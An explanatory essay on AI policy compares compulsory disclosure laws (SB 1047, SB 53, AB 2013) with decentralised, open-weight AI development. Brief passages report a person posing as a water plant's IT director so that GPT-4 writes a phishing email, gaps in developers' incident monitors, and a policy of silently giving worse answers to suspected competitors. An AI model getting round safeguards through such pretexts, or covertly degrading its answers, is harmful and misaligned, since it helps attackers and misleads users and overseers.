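# Transparency requirements and decentralised innovation as strategies for AI development

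## What do the two strategies propose?

Transparency requirements and decentralised innovation are two strategies for steering the development of artificial intelligence. A transparency requirement is a legal duty on developers to disclose information about their AI models to the public, a regulator or an auditor. Decentralised innovation is AI development by many independent actors who need no permission and can build on each other's work. People who favour disclosure tend to worry that a few companies are building very powerful systems out of public view, while those who favour decentralisation tend to worry that the same companies, perhaps with a government's help, will end up controlling the technology. Someone can hold both worries, but people in policy debates tend to treat the strategies as opposed, largely because a Californian bill of 2024 bundled disclosure with much heavier duties.

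### Models and developers

Both strategies concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the frontier developers that train them. Lawmakers need a more precise test than "most capable", and several have chosen the amount of computation used in training. California sets its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in its analysis *SB 53* that progress has come mostly from putting more resources into training, so the models that require the most computation are generally the most advanced. But computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, noted in February 2024 that the threshold might not even cover GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and that small open models kept matching older large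 ones with a fraction of the parameters.

Those parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and modify it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's website, app or programming interface, so the developer can watch for misuse, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. "Open source" is a stricter term, though politicians often use it for open-weight models too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for models whose makers also release materials such as source code, training data and documentation, and let people use and change them for any purpose. The report adds that experts still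 disagree about which parts must be available.

Arguments about open weights usually depend on marginal risk, which is the risk a released model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. A model adds almost no risk by providing information that people can find in any library.

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It typically has an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the company will apply certain safeguards before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, most of them with no legal duty to do so. A transparency norm is an expectation of disclosure that rests on custom, voluntary commitment or outside pressure, whether or not the law also requires disclosure.

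### Who learns what

The term "transparency" doesn't specify who gets to see the information. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the bill behind the dispute, provided for three audiences. It required developers to publish their safety and security protocols, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. It let the state's attorney general demand the unredacted text, and required developers to report safety incidents to that office within 72 hours of learning of them. From 2026, an outside auditor with access to unredacted material would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

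These audiences can't easily replace one another. Publication lets rivals, journalists and academics test a company's claims, but the public version contains the least detail because the company removes its secrets first. A regulator can see those secrets and act on them, but citizens have to trust that it does. SB 1047, for example, would have exempted both the full protocol and the full audit report from California's public records law. An auditor gets closest to a company's daily practice, but under the bill the developer would have hired its own auditor. Employees are the only source of information the company would rather keep to itself, which is why nearly every proposal of this kind includes whistleblower protection.

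The subject matter varies just as much. A law can require a developer to disclose the training data and computation that went into a model, its test results, or the company's safety plans. It can also require reports of incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or a failure of the controls on it. US state laws now use the term "critical safety incidents" for the events that frontier developers must report. Disclosure can also cover internal use. A company may use a new model in its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it at all, and a duty that begins at release doesn't cover that use. The developer's duties in SB 1047 covered testing, safety plans and incidents, but not training data.

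### What "decentralised" can mean

Decentralised innovation can also mean different things. It can mean that many firms compete, each training its own models, all of which may be closed. It can also mean that developers release weights and thousands of others adapt them, even if only a handful of companies can afford the original training. Startups depend heavily on this second arrangement. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted that many of them use open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. Such an ecosystem looks decentralised to those adapting the models, but it may still depend on one large company's willingness to release its weights.

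In the most radical form of decentralised innovation, training happens on many owners' computers. Participants with ordinary internet connections each do part of the calculation and pool the results, so nobody needs to own a giant data centre. This matters to regulators because large-scale training normally happens in a few buildings, whose operators can be given legal duties. SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computation to train a covered model, and it defined a cluster by data-centre networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Scattered machines on home connections would have fallen outside that definition. Their owners might still have counted as a developer, since the bill's definition of a "person" included groups acting in concert, but they would have been much harder for an attorney general to find.

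People support decentralised innovation for different reasons. A startup founder may care about cost and not needing permission. Supporters of defensive acceleration, a programme for speeding up protective technologies while keeping control of them dispersed, care about safety and who holds power.

Releasing weights is a kind of transparency, but only about the finished model. Someone who downloads it can probe it for weaknesses, but cannot learn from the weights which tests it failed before release or what else the company is running internally. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure, and the average was about 40. Among the developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, so a company can release its weights and disclose little else. Open developers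 score higher on average, but that average describes none of the five, because their scores fall into two distant clusters. A company can also disclose a great deal about a model that it doesn't let anyone download. Writer, which sells to businesses and is not among the five companies the index lists as open, scored in the top three overall.

### The fight over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version required a developer to determine before training that it could reasonably rule out any hazardous capability in the finished model, or to train the model under strict state controls. A developer that made a false determination risked a perjury charge. The bill also covered models below the computation threshold if they performed similarly to those above it, so it would have applied to small developers that trained models efficiently.

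Ball responded within days. He thought the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models", mostly because developers cannot foresee everything a model will be able to do or how strangers will use it. They can roughly predict its benchmark scores before training, but not each particular ability. Ball posed as the IT director of a water treatment plant and got GPT-4, a closed model with extensive safety testing, to write an email that could be used to phish the plant's staff. He argued that the maker of an open model would find it even harder to rule out such misuse, because anyone can switch off the model's safety features. He added that Apple cannot guarantee that nobody will commit a crime with a MacBook.

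Wiener conceded a good deal. According to Kohler (2024) in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an account for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the amendments removed the criminal penalty for perjury, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". The final text covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with large and expensive modifications of them. It also roughly accounted for marginal risk by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

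One duty that open developers could not easily accept remained in the bill. It forbade a developer to release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. A violation that led to actual harm or an imminent threat could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. A company with a closed model can control its derivatives, but a company that had published its weights would have been answerable for the work of people it had never met. The real conflict seems to have been over this liability, as the critics whom Kohler quotes have little to say against publishing a safety protocol.

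Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. So did Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, who thought nobody would build on a model its developer might have to shut down. The final text weakened that objection by limiting the shutdown duty to models the developer controls. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, supported the bill, and Anthropic gave it measured support after winning amendments. About 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in its favour, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

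Both sides appealed to transparency. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* defended open weights on the ground that outsiders can find and report flaws in them. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, supported the bill. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they argued that the public needed more than voluntary disclosure. They alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures and had threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity if they criticised the company. They also pointed out that the companies had already promised governments most of what the bill demanded. The bill would have made the companies show that they were keeping those promises.

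Both houses passed SB 1047 in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention open models or object to disclosure, and he rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting. But by then both sides were less willing to compromise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor speaking on a Lawfare podcast after the veto, called the bill a "litmus test" for membership of the AI safety community.

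### The Ball and Kokotajlo proposal

Two and a half weeks after the veto, Ball and Kokotajlo published a proposal together. They had taken opposite sides on SB 1047 and wrote that they disagreed about it still. Their essay, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), offers four measures, which a government could impose or companies could adopt on their own:

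1. When a frontier developer first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, it informs the public. It need not reveal how it got there, and a federal institute could pass on the news without naming the company.
2. Developers publish the documents that set out how their models should behave, as Anthropic had done with its constitution for Claude and OpenAI with its model spec.
3. Developers publish their safety cases, meaning their arguments that a model will keep to its intended goals or at least will not cause a catastrophe. They may redact them, and no regulator has to approve them.
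4. Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks get legal protection, with the final wording of SB 1047 as a starting point.

The argument for the list starts from how little is known about where AI is heading. Neither Ball nor Kokotajlo claimed to know whether AI would matter about as much as word processing or would surpass human beings at nearly everything. The people best placed to judge worked inside a few companies that had largely stopped publishing their research. In that situation, the two wrote, a legislature might pass clueless laws or fail to pass necessary ones, and a company might build something of enormous consequence more or less in secret.

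Ball and Kokotajlo could both sign the proposal because it addresses the concerns each had raised. It forbids no release and makes nobody liable for a stranger's modifications, so Ball's main objection to SB 1047 does not apply. It also addresses Kokotajlo's complaint that outsiders had to take OpenAI's word. It requires nothing about training data and drops the annual auditor. One weakness of the first measure is that developers define major capabilities in their own safety plans, so a company with a vague plan would seldom have anything to announce. Still, the essay separated disclosure from the rest of SB 1047, and California did something similar a year later when it enacted SB 53, a narrower law based mainly on disclosure.

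Although two opponents could agree on disclosure, it may not work, and it may burden open developers. The two strategies could have four important effects, and people often argue about one while taking another for granted. Compulsory disclosure may make frontier developers behave more safely, or it may only produce documents. It may also alter competition if large companies can handle the paperwork and small ones cannot. Spreading AI development among many actors may strengthen society's defences or give dangerous capabilities to people whom nobody can stop. It may also reduce the largest companies' market power or leave it about the same.

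## Why might compulsory disclosure make AI safer?

The argument for compulsory disclosure has five steps:

1. Developers know more about the dangers of their models than anyone outside does.
2. A legal duty to disclose moves some of this knowledge to outsiders.
3. Outsiders use it to find mistakes, compare companies and press for change.
4. Developers see this coming and take more care.
5. Lawmakers get evidence that helps them write better rules later.

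Compulsory disclosure could make AI safer even if only one of its two expected effects occurred. Lawmakers could learn something useful from what developers publish even if developers took no more care than before, and developers might take more care even if no legislature ever acted on the disclosures.

### What developers know

Developers know the most about their models, including what data they trained them on, what safety problems came up during development and how the models did on internal tests. Much of this never becomes public, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers' disclosure scores averaged 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for how they reduce risks and 15 percent for the effects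 of their models in use.

But developers don't know about every incident either. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper that applies ideas from criminology to misbehaving AI systems, describes a "dark figure" of incidents that are never recorded. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 percent of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases, and Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. Companies can't disclose incidents they haven't noticed, so a disclosure law is much less useful if it doesn't also require them to look for incidents.

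Bommasani and colleagues base part of their case for compulsory disclosure on two industries that knew more than they admitted. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while they funded public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but the company publicly called such projections speculative.

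These analogies support disclosure less than they seem to. Independent scientists had published strong evidence against smoking by the mid-1950s, and ExxonMobil's projections agreed with academic ones. The facts were available, but the companies worked hard to make people doubt them. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency alone would not have been enough, and conclude that someone independent has to check what companies say. But the case for disclosure is stronger in AI in one respect. A cancer researcher in 1954 could study smokers without asking a tobacco company, whereas nobody outside a frontier developer can study an unreleased model without the developer's agreement.

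### From publication to pressure

Bommasani and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, and governments have limited staff. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) is more sceptical that ordinary consumers would use the information. Americans taking out a federal home loan face 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and do little to curb predatory lending. The paper recommends writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else. It adds that consumers can put pressure on a company only if they have a real alternative, and that developers may relabel or cherry-pick their datasets instead of using less sensitive data.

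Consumer pressure looks weaker still against catastrophic risks. Someone who dislikes how a company handles personal data can protect their data from then on by switching chatbots, but switching doesn't protect anyone from an epidemic that another company's model helped to start. For disclosure to reduce these risks, the pressure will have to come mostly from people with more leverage than a subscriber, such as legislators, insurers, large customers and the company's own staff.

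Bommasani and colleagues hope that disclosure will produce a "race to the top". Once companies publish their safety measures and outsiders verify them, a company that does less than its rivals will stand out. This seems plausible if the companies publish comparable information. If each chooses its own tests and its own definition of a serious risk, outsiders may not be able to tell which company is more careful, even after reading every document.

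Compulsory disclosure might make developers take more care even if few people read what they publish. An executive who knows that a bad test result will appear under the company's name has a reason to fix the problem first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says that documentation strongly influences incentives when outsiders scrutinise it, because the public and the courts can then judge how well a developer manages its risks. However, the threat of consequences must be credible. A company that has published several alarming documents without consequence will probably stop worrying about the next one.

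### Why companies may disclose too little on their own

A company that is candid about safety gets the bad headlines and perhaps the lawsuits, while much of the benefit goes to others. Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, expect safety reports to help developers as well as policymakers make better decisions, and a company can learn from its rivals' reports without publishing any of its own. Candour also exposes a company to criticism that a silent developer could more easily avoid. *Deviant Machines*, for example, could criticise the gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring because the two companies had published the details.

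Liability also discourages companies from disclosing what they know. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes an insurance system for AI agents, cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) suggests that fear of lawsuits or of investors' reactions might explain some of the vague language about AI in company reports. A duty to disclose that applies to every large developer removes part of the risk of being honest, because no company draws attention merely by publishing.

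In *AI Model Facts*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault thinks competition may lead AI companies to disclose information without much compulsion. Social media companies came to publish reports on how they moderate content, and AI companies might likewise compete to offer the most useful information. The safety frameworks that AI companies have published voluntarily are some evidence for his view. Companies would also have another reason to disclose if customers took silence as a bad sign.

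But customers would have to notice what was missing, and a company that publishes voluntarily can stop. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argued that a law would prevent developers from withdrawing their disclosures as models become more powerful. This is probably the best argument against relying on goodwill, because a company has the strongest reason to withhold information when it has found something alarming, which is also when outsiders most need to know.

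### What the main proponents want

Newsom commissioned the California report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, one of the report's three leaders, had opposed the bill. The final version came out in June 2025 and endorsed no particular legislation, though State Senator Wiener's office said his next bill, SB 53, drew on its recommendations.

The report's slogan is "trust but verify". Developers understand their own models best, so the state should use what they know, but others must be able to check it. Bommasani and colleagues want more disclosure about how companies obtain data, manage risks, protect their model weights and test models before release, and about how people use the models afterwards. They add several ways to check the companies' claims:

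- Outside researchers would get legal protection, or a "safe harbour", for testing models. Companies' terms of service often forbid such work, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit.
- Employees would get protection for reporting more than violations of the law, because a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without doing anything illegal.
- Developers and users would report harmful incidents after release, much as people report aviation incidents or side effects of vaccines.

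All these arguments assume that AI companies could disclose much more with little harm to security, innovation or trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues think they could. In economic terms, they think companies are nowhere near Pareto efficiency, the point at which nobody can gain more of one good without giving up some of another. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use. The claim is fairly convincing for safety procedures but less so for training data, which some developers regard as one of their main advantages.

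Anthropic's narrower *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, published in July 2025, would require a developer to publish a safety framework covering two kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and serious harm from models acting against the intentions of their developers and users. With each new model, the developer would also publish a summary of its tests, their results and any safeguards the safety framework required. It could redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but would have to identify and briefly justify each omission. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations after giving the company 30 days to fix them.

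The proposal would exempt small companies. Anthropic suggested, as examples, a cutoff of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

Anthropic's framework relies much more on trusting developers than the California report's recommendations do. It requires neither outside audits nor incident reporting, and developers certify their own compliance. The main check is a ban on lying about that compliance. Because existing whistleblower laws often protect only people who report something illegal, the ban would give employees who expose a false certification a better claim to protection. Anthropic acknowledged that the framework resembles what it and other leading developers were already doing. The law would therefore have required little change from Anthropic, which makes the proposal convenient for the company but not necessarily wrong.

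Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the clearest case for disclosure as a way to gather evidence before writing detailed rules. In June 2025 he argued that a national transparency standard would help Congress decide whether it needed to do more, as The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported. A year later he explained that nobody had known exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure, he reasoned, could produce the evidence for more precise laws. Ball and Kokotajlo started from a similar uncertainty in their proposal for the Foundation for American Innovation. This approach fails if legislators treat a disclosure law as the end of the matter and never act on the evidence.

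### Can a government compel companies to speak?

American companies have a constitutional argument against disclosure laws. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and an order to publish something regulates what a company says. A law's chances then depend heavily on which test a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

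| Test | Where it applies | What the law must do | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone must say | Serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it | Laws rarely survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | Directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary | Laws can survive |
| *Zauderer* review | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | Reasonably relate to a substantial interest without an undue burden | Most laws survive |

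Until recently, courts usually applied the lenient *Zauderer* standard to factual disclosure laws. But in 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law that made crisis pregnancy centres disclose facts about their services, and some judges have since treated fewer disclosures as uncontroversial, or even as commercial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, later blocked Californian laws that required online companies to report on risks to children and on content moderation. Perault thinks many AI proposals would fail too, because they would make developers speculate about future dangers and so express views on a contested subject. He also notes that the court applied the First Amendment in the children's case to reports that only the government would see, so confidential reporting may not avoid the problem.

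The first big test in AI concerns training data. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013, a Californian law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data they use. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026. He thought it probably regulated commercial speech, since, as the excerpt of his ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) explains, the information helps people decide whether to use one model or another. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test and warned that xAI might still win. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

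A broad ruling for xAI could endanger the safety disclosures in SB 53 and in similar laws in New York and Illinois, but two defenders of the challenged law interviewed for Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* thought that the company would probably lose. Not all free-speech advocates side with xAI. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute argued that transparency laws can break large technology companies' monopoly on information about their systems.

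A climate case may be a better guide to how safety disclosures will fare. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains the court's ruling of 9 November 2026 on two Californian laws. The court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It blocked a requirement to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, because these involve predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and the court might treat AI differently. But a list of data sources looks a lot like a count of emissions, while an estimate of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon looks more like a forecast. If the analogy holds, such risk estimates, which matter most for safety, will be the hardest disclosures to compel.

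Careful drafting may avoid much of this. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts connected to the product instead of judgements. A law could require a developer to publish which tests it ran and the results, without making it say how worried it is. It could also require the developer to publish the safety framework it already follows. In the content moderation case, the judges suggested that a state could make companies disclose their existing policies.

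Companies that win with this objection might also regret it, because a legislature that can't require them to describe the risks of AI might regulate those risks directly. One of the court's reasons for blocking the climate risk reports was that California could have regulated emissions instead.

### Secrets and dangerous knowledge

xAI also makes a commercial objection. It calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and says that its datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. This would be a powerful complaint against a law that demanded the datasets themselves, or a recipe for building them. AB 2013 asks for general sources and characteristics, and developers can give the amount of data as a range. Bommasani and colleagues suggest publishing what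 competitors already know and giving sensitive commercial information to the government, provided that it can keep the information secure.

Publishing safety information can be dangerous. A detailed account of how a model helped a tester with a pathogen might help someone else do the same. Bommasani and colleagues would publish general descriptions of risks, but would first send the details of a particular vulnerability to the people who can fix it, as computer security researchers do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, reports support for a tiered system that would share broad findings widely and reserve detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. However, each restriction excludes some outsiders who might have found a mistake.

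Disclosure might also make companies race. A developer that learns how much an unreleased model is speeding up a rival's research may decide to hurry. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) considers this risk minimal, because better information for regulators and other third parties would make oversight more effective. That argument is more reassuring if the most sensitive facts go only to regulators than if competitors can read them too.

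### The incentive not to look

A company that must report every danger it finds has a reason to find fewer. It can run easier tests, tell staff not to put their worries in writing, or leave some internal use unmonitored. This objection is more troubling than the one about secrets, because a disclosure law could leave even the company knowing less about the dangers.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* replies that companies already have this incentive. Lawyers publish guidance on how to write corporate documents to minimise the risk of litigation, and companies have sometimes lost in court because their staff had recorded a danger. The paper cites *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, the case about the Pinto's fuel tank. It concludes that the law should require documentation and open it to scrutiny, so that failing to keep records is itself a violation.

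The reply answers the objection only if the law makes companies investigate, because a duty only to report known dangers gives companies a reason not to look for them. Anthropic's proposal falls in between. A developer would have to describe how it assesses catastrophic risks and publish the results, but could largely choose its own tests. A company that preferred not to know about dangers could therefore choose undemanding tests, though outside experts might notice.

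Lawmakers can also make companies more willing to report honestly. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop proposed safe harbours, which would shield companies from some liability for what they report, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends anonymised reports to a government database. Aviation offers a model, as NASA collects confidential incident reports for the US aviation regulator. But disclosure is supposed to make developers take more care because they fear the consequences of exposure, and these protections weaken that fear. A sensible regime probably needs both confidential reporting, which is better for learning from accidents, and public reporting, which is better for putting pressure on careless companies.

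*Deviant Machines* proposes that companies count the failures they contained as well as those they did not, so that vigilance reflects well on them. A developer that looked hard for failures could then point to many contained cases, while a suspiciously low total would raise questions.

### Is disclosure too weak?

A company could publish a test showing that its new model gives novices real help with a biological weapon, release the model anyway, and still comply fully with a law that required only disclosure. Some scholars use the term "transparency washing" for efforts at openness that lead to no substantive change. Bommasani and colleagues reply that public disclosure lets the media, researchers and civil society act alongside governments, and that the state should plan in advance how it will use what it learns. But outsiders need some power over the company. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026),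 which compared AI incidents with companies' filings to investors, suggests that even disclosures come to reflect harms only where someone can hold the company to account.

Other critics want binding standards. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rated SB 53 against ten principles and found at best partial alignment with any of them. Marking down a disclosure law for lacking rules on explainability is a little unfair. The analysis's stronger criticism is that SB 53 gives the public "disclosure of intentions" without an independent audit, a dedicated regulator or any power to stop a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that if disclosure revealed an imminent catastrophe, federal experts would need the legal authority to respond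 at once.

Amodei has moved some way towards these critics. In June 2026 he wrote that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He still described transparency as the right approach for the earlier period, but he now thinks stronger rules are needed.

People who want to halt frontier development object that a disclosure law lets a company do something extremely dangerous as long as the company describes it properly. If the danger is as large and as close as they believe, waiting for published evidence is a mistake, because the catastrophe itself might be the first decisive evidence. Most supporters of disclosure think the size of the danger is still uncertain, and that a halt would give up great benefits because of a guess.

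Yet a halt would need disclosure too, since no government could enforce a limit on training without knowing who was training what. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that rules for keeping AI systems under human control would be far easier to work out and enforce if companies opened all their research to view. It objects that outside evaluators currently have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to share with the public.

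## Why might spreading AI development among many make it safer?

Disclosure leaves frontier development with a few companies and lets outsiders look in. Supporters of decentralised innovation want more people to do the work themselves. They give four reasons why this could be safer, each with its own assumptions:

| Argument | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| No company or state gains decisive power | Spreading the models also spreads the power, and nobody can turn a small lead into control |
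| Many researchers find and fix more flaws | They share what they find, and the fixes reach models already in use |
| Defenders everywhere get the tools attackers have | Defenders use them in time, and attack isn't much easier than defence |
| Many experiments discover more than a few planned ones | Society can recover from the experiments that fail |

One of these arguments can fail while another holds. If attacking became much easier than defending, open models would be a poor way to protect a hospital from hackers, but they might still keep one company from dominating everyone else.

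### Keeping anyone from gaining decisive power

In a 2023 essay quoted in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worried that very few people might soon be able to run a country. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he feared that similar technology would let "a 500-person political elite, or even a 5-person board" rule with an iron fist. A dictator now needs soldiers who are willing to fight, but robot soldiers would remove that check.

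Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic, shares the fear. He is also a founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In a December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he called the concentration of AI power one of the biggest existential risks, especially if governments join with the companies that control the flow of information. He thinks history supports this fear much better than it supports stories of AI killing everyone, because people with too much power have often done horrible things.

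In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski gives a smaller and more recent example. Anthropic adopted a policy that allowed its product to silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems, then reversed it after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's belief that it was entitled to adopt it. He accepts that many people at the leading companies are thoughtful, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system".

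This seems to me the best of the four arguments, because it doesn't require anyone to predict which company or government will behave badly.

But power depends on computing hardware as well as access to models. A student with one graphics card and a company with a giant data centre can download the same weights, but the company can run vastly more copies. Verdon admits that the hardware is concentrated: Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best chips, and ASML supplies the machines for making them. His company is trying to develop an alternative.

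Konwinski proposes a research commons in which academics and companies would share frontier-scale computing, the latest models and technical staff, supported by public and philanthropic money. He doesn't expect it to match the largest companies' budgets, and he rejects "openness at all costs". Such a commons would spread the ability to do frontier research, which releasing model weights can't do alone, but someone would have to decide who gets to use the computers.

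### How d/acc differs from e/acc

Buterin's alternative to e/acc is defensive acceleration, or d/acc. The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential, the last meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants people to build things that make defence easier relative to attack, without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks these aims support each other because free and decentralised societies do well when people can easily protect themselves. When they can't, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

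He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and prediction markets give early warning, cheap pocket devices detect the virus in a room's air, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open instructions. Around 60 percent of people wear masks or stay home when their devices tell them to. Together with good air filters, this is enough to end the outbreak without a lockdown order.

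Verdon relies much more on the market to choose good technologies. He compares AI systems to wolves that people bred into dogs, because customers pay for the systems they find useful and those systems spread. When his interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether there was any case for caution, Verdon replied that "the market will exhibit caution". Fridman objected that markets contain manipulation and bad information, and Verdon answered that this is why people need free speech and freedom of information.

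That answer leaves out harm to third parties. A good hacking tool serves the criminal who buys it but harms his victims, and perfect information would only help him choose a better one. Nielsen argues more generally that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply because people benefit whether or not they pay. Buterin agrees that profit won't steer technology well enough, and he has spent years designing ways to fund public goods without a central planner.

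Buterin's main criticism of decentralisation without a focus on defence is that it may prevent one group's dictatorship but, if attack is easy, still leaves a constant danger of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then staying in charge for good. He also thinks this kind of decentralisation has no good answer to AI systems taking power from humans as a whole.

He is just as critical of central control in the name of safety, because "the center is often itself the source of risk". He cites Covid, writing that government-funded research may have caused the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The first claim is still disputed, but the second alone shows how one authority's mistake can mislead people worldwide.

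Buterin and Verdon debated in 2026 in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (Beff Jezos is Verdon's online pseudonym). According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin thought it would be worth delaying human-level AI by four years but not by four hundred, and doubted whether humanity could really choose the delay.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that a culture of building defensive technology is unlikely to last, because incentives often shape culture and people may drop d/acc once it requires sacrifices. Buterin partly answers this objection by proposing legal liability, which would give people a financial reason to invest in defence.

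### More people looking for flaws

Fortune (2026) reported that twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, had signed an open letter defending open-weight models. In the letter (Microsoft, 2026), they argue that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities, while closed ones can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They also warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

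The letter relies on the history of open-source software, where strangers read the code and report mistakes. Dario Amodei of Anthropic disputed this comparison in a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, arguing that nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. He is right, but researchers who have the weights can still alter a model's internal workings, retrain it, look for hidden behaviours and repeat one another's experiments, and the developer can't cut off their access. Konwinski summarises the principle as "Safety is error correction."

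Repairing a model is harder than finding its flaws. A software project can release a patch, although many users will be slow to install it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but the old one stays available, and anyone who benefits from the flaw will keep using it. The case for having many researchers look for flaws is therefore stronger for improving the next model than for making an existing one safe.

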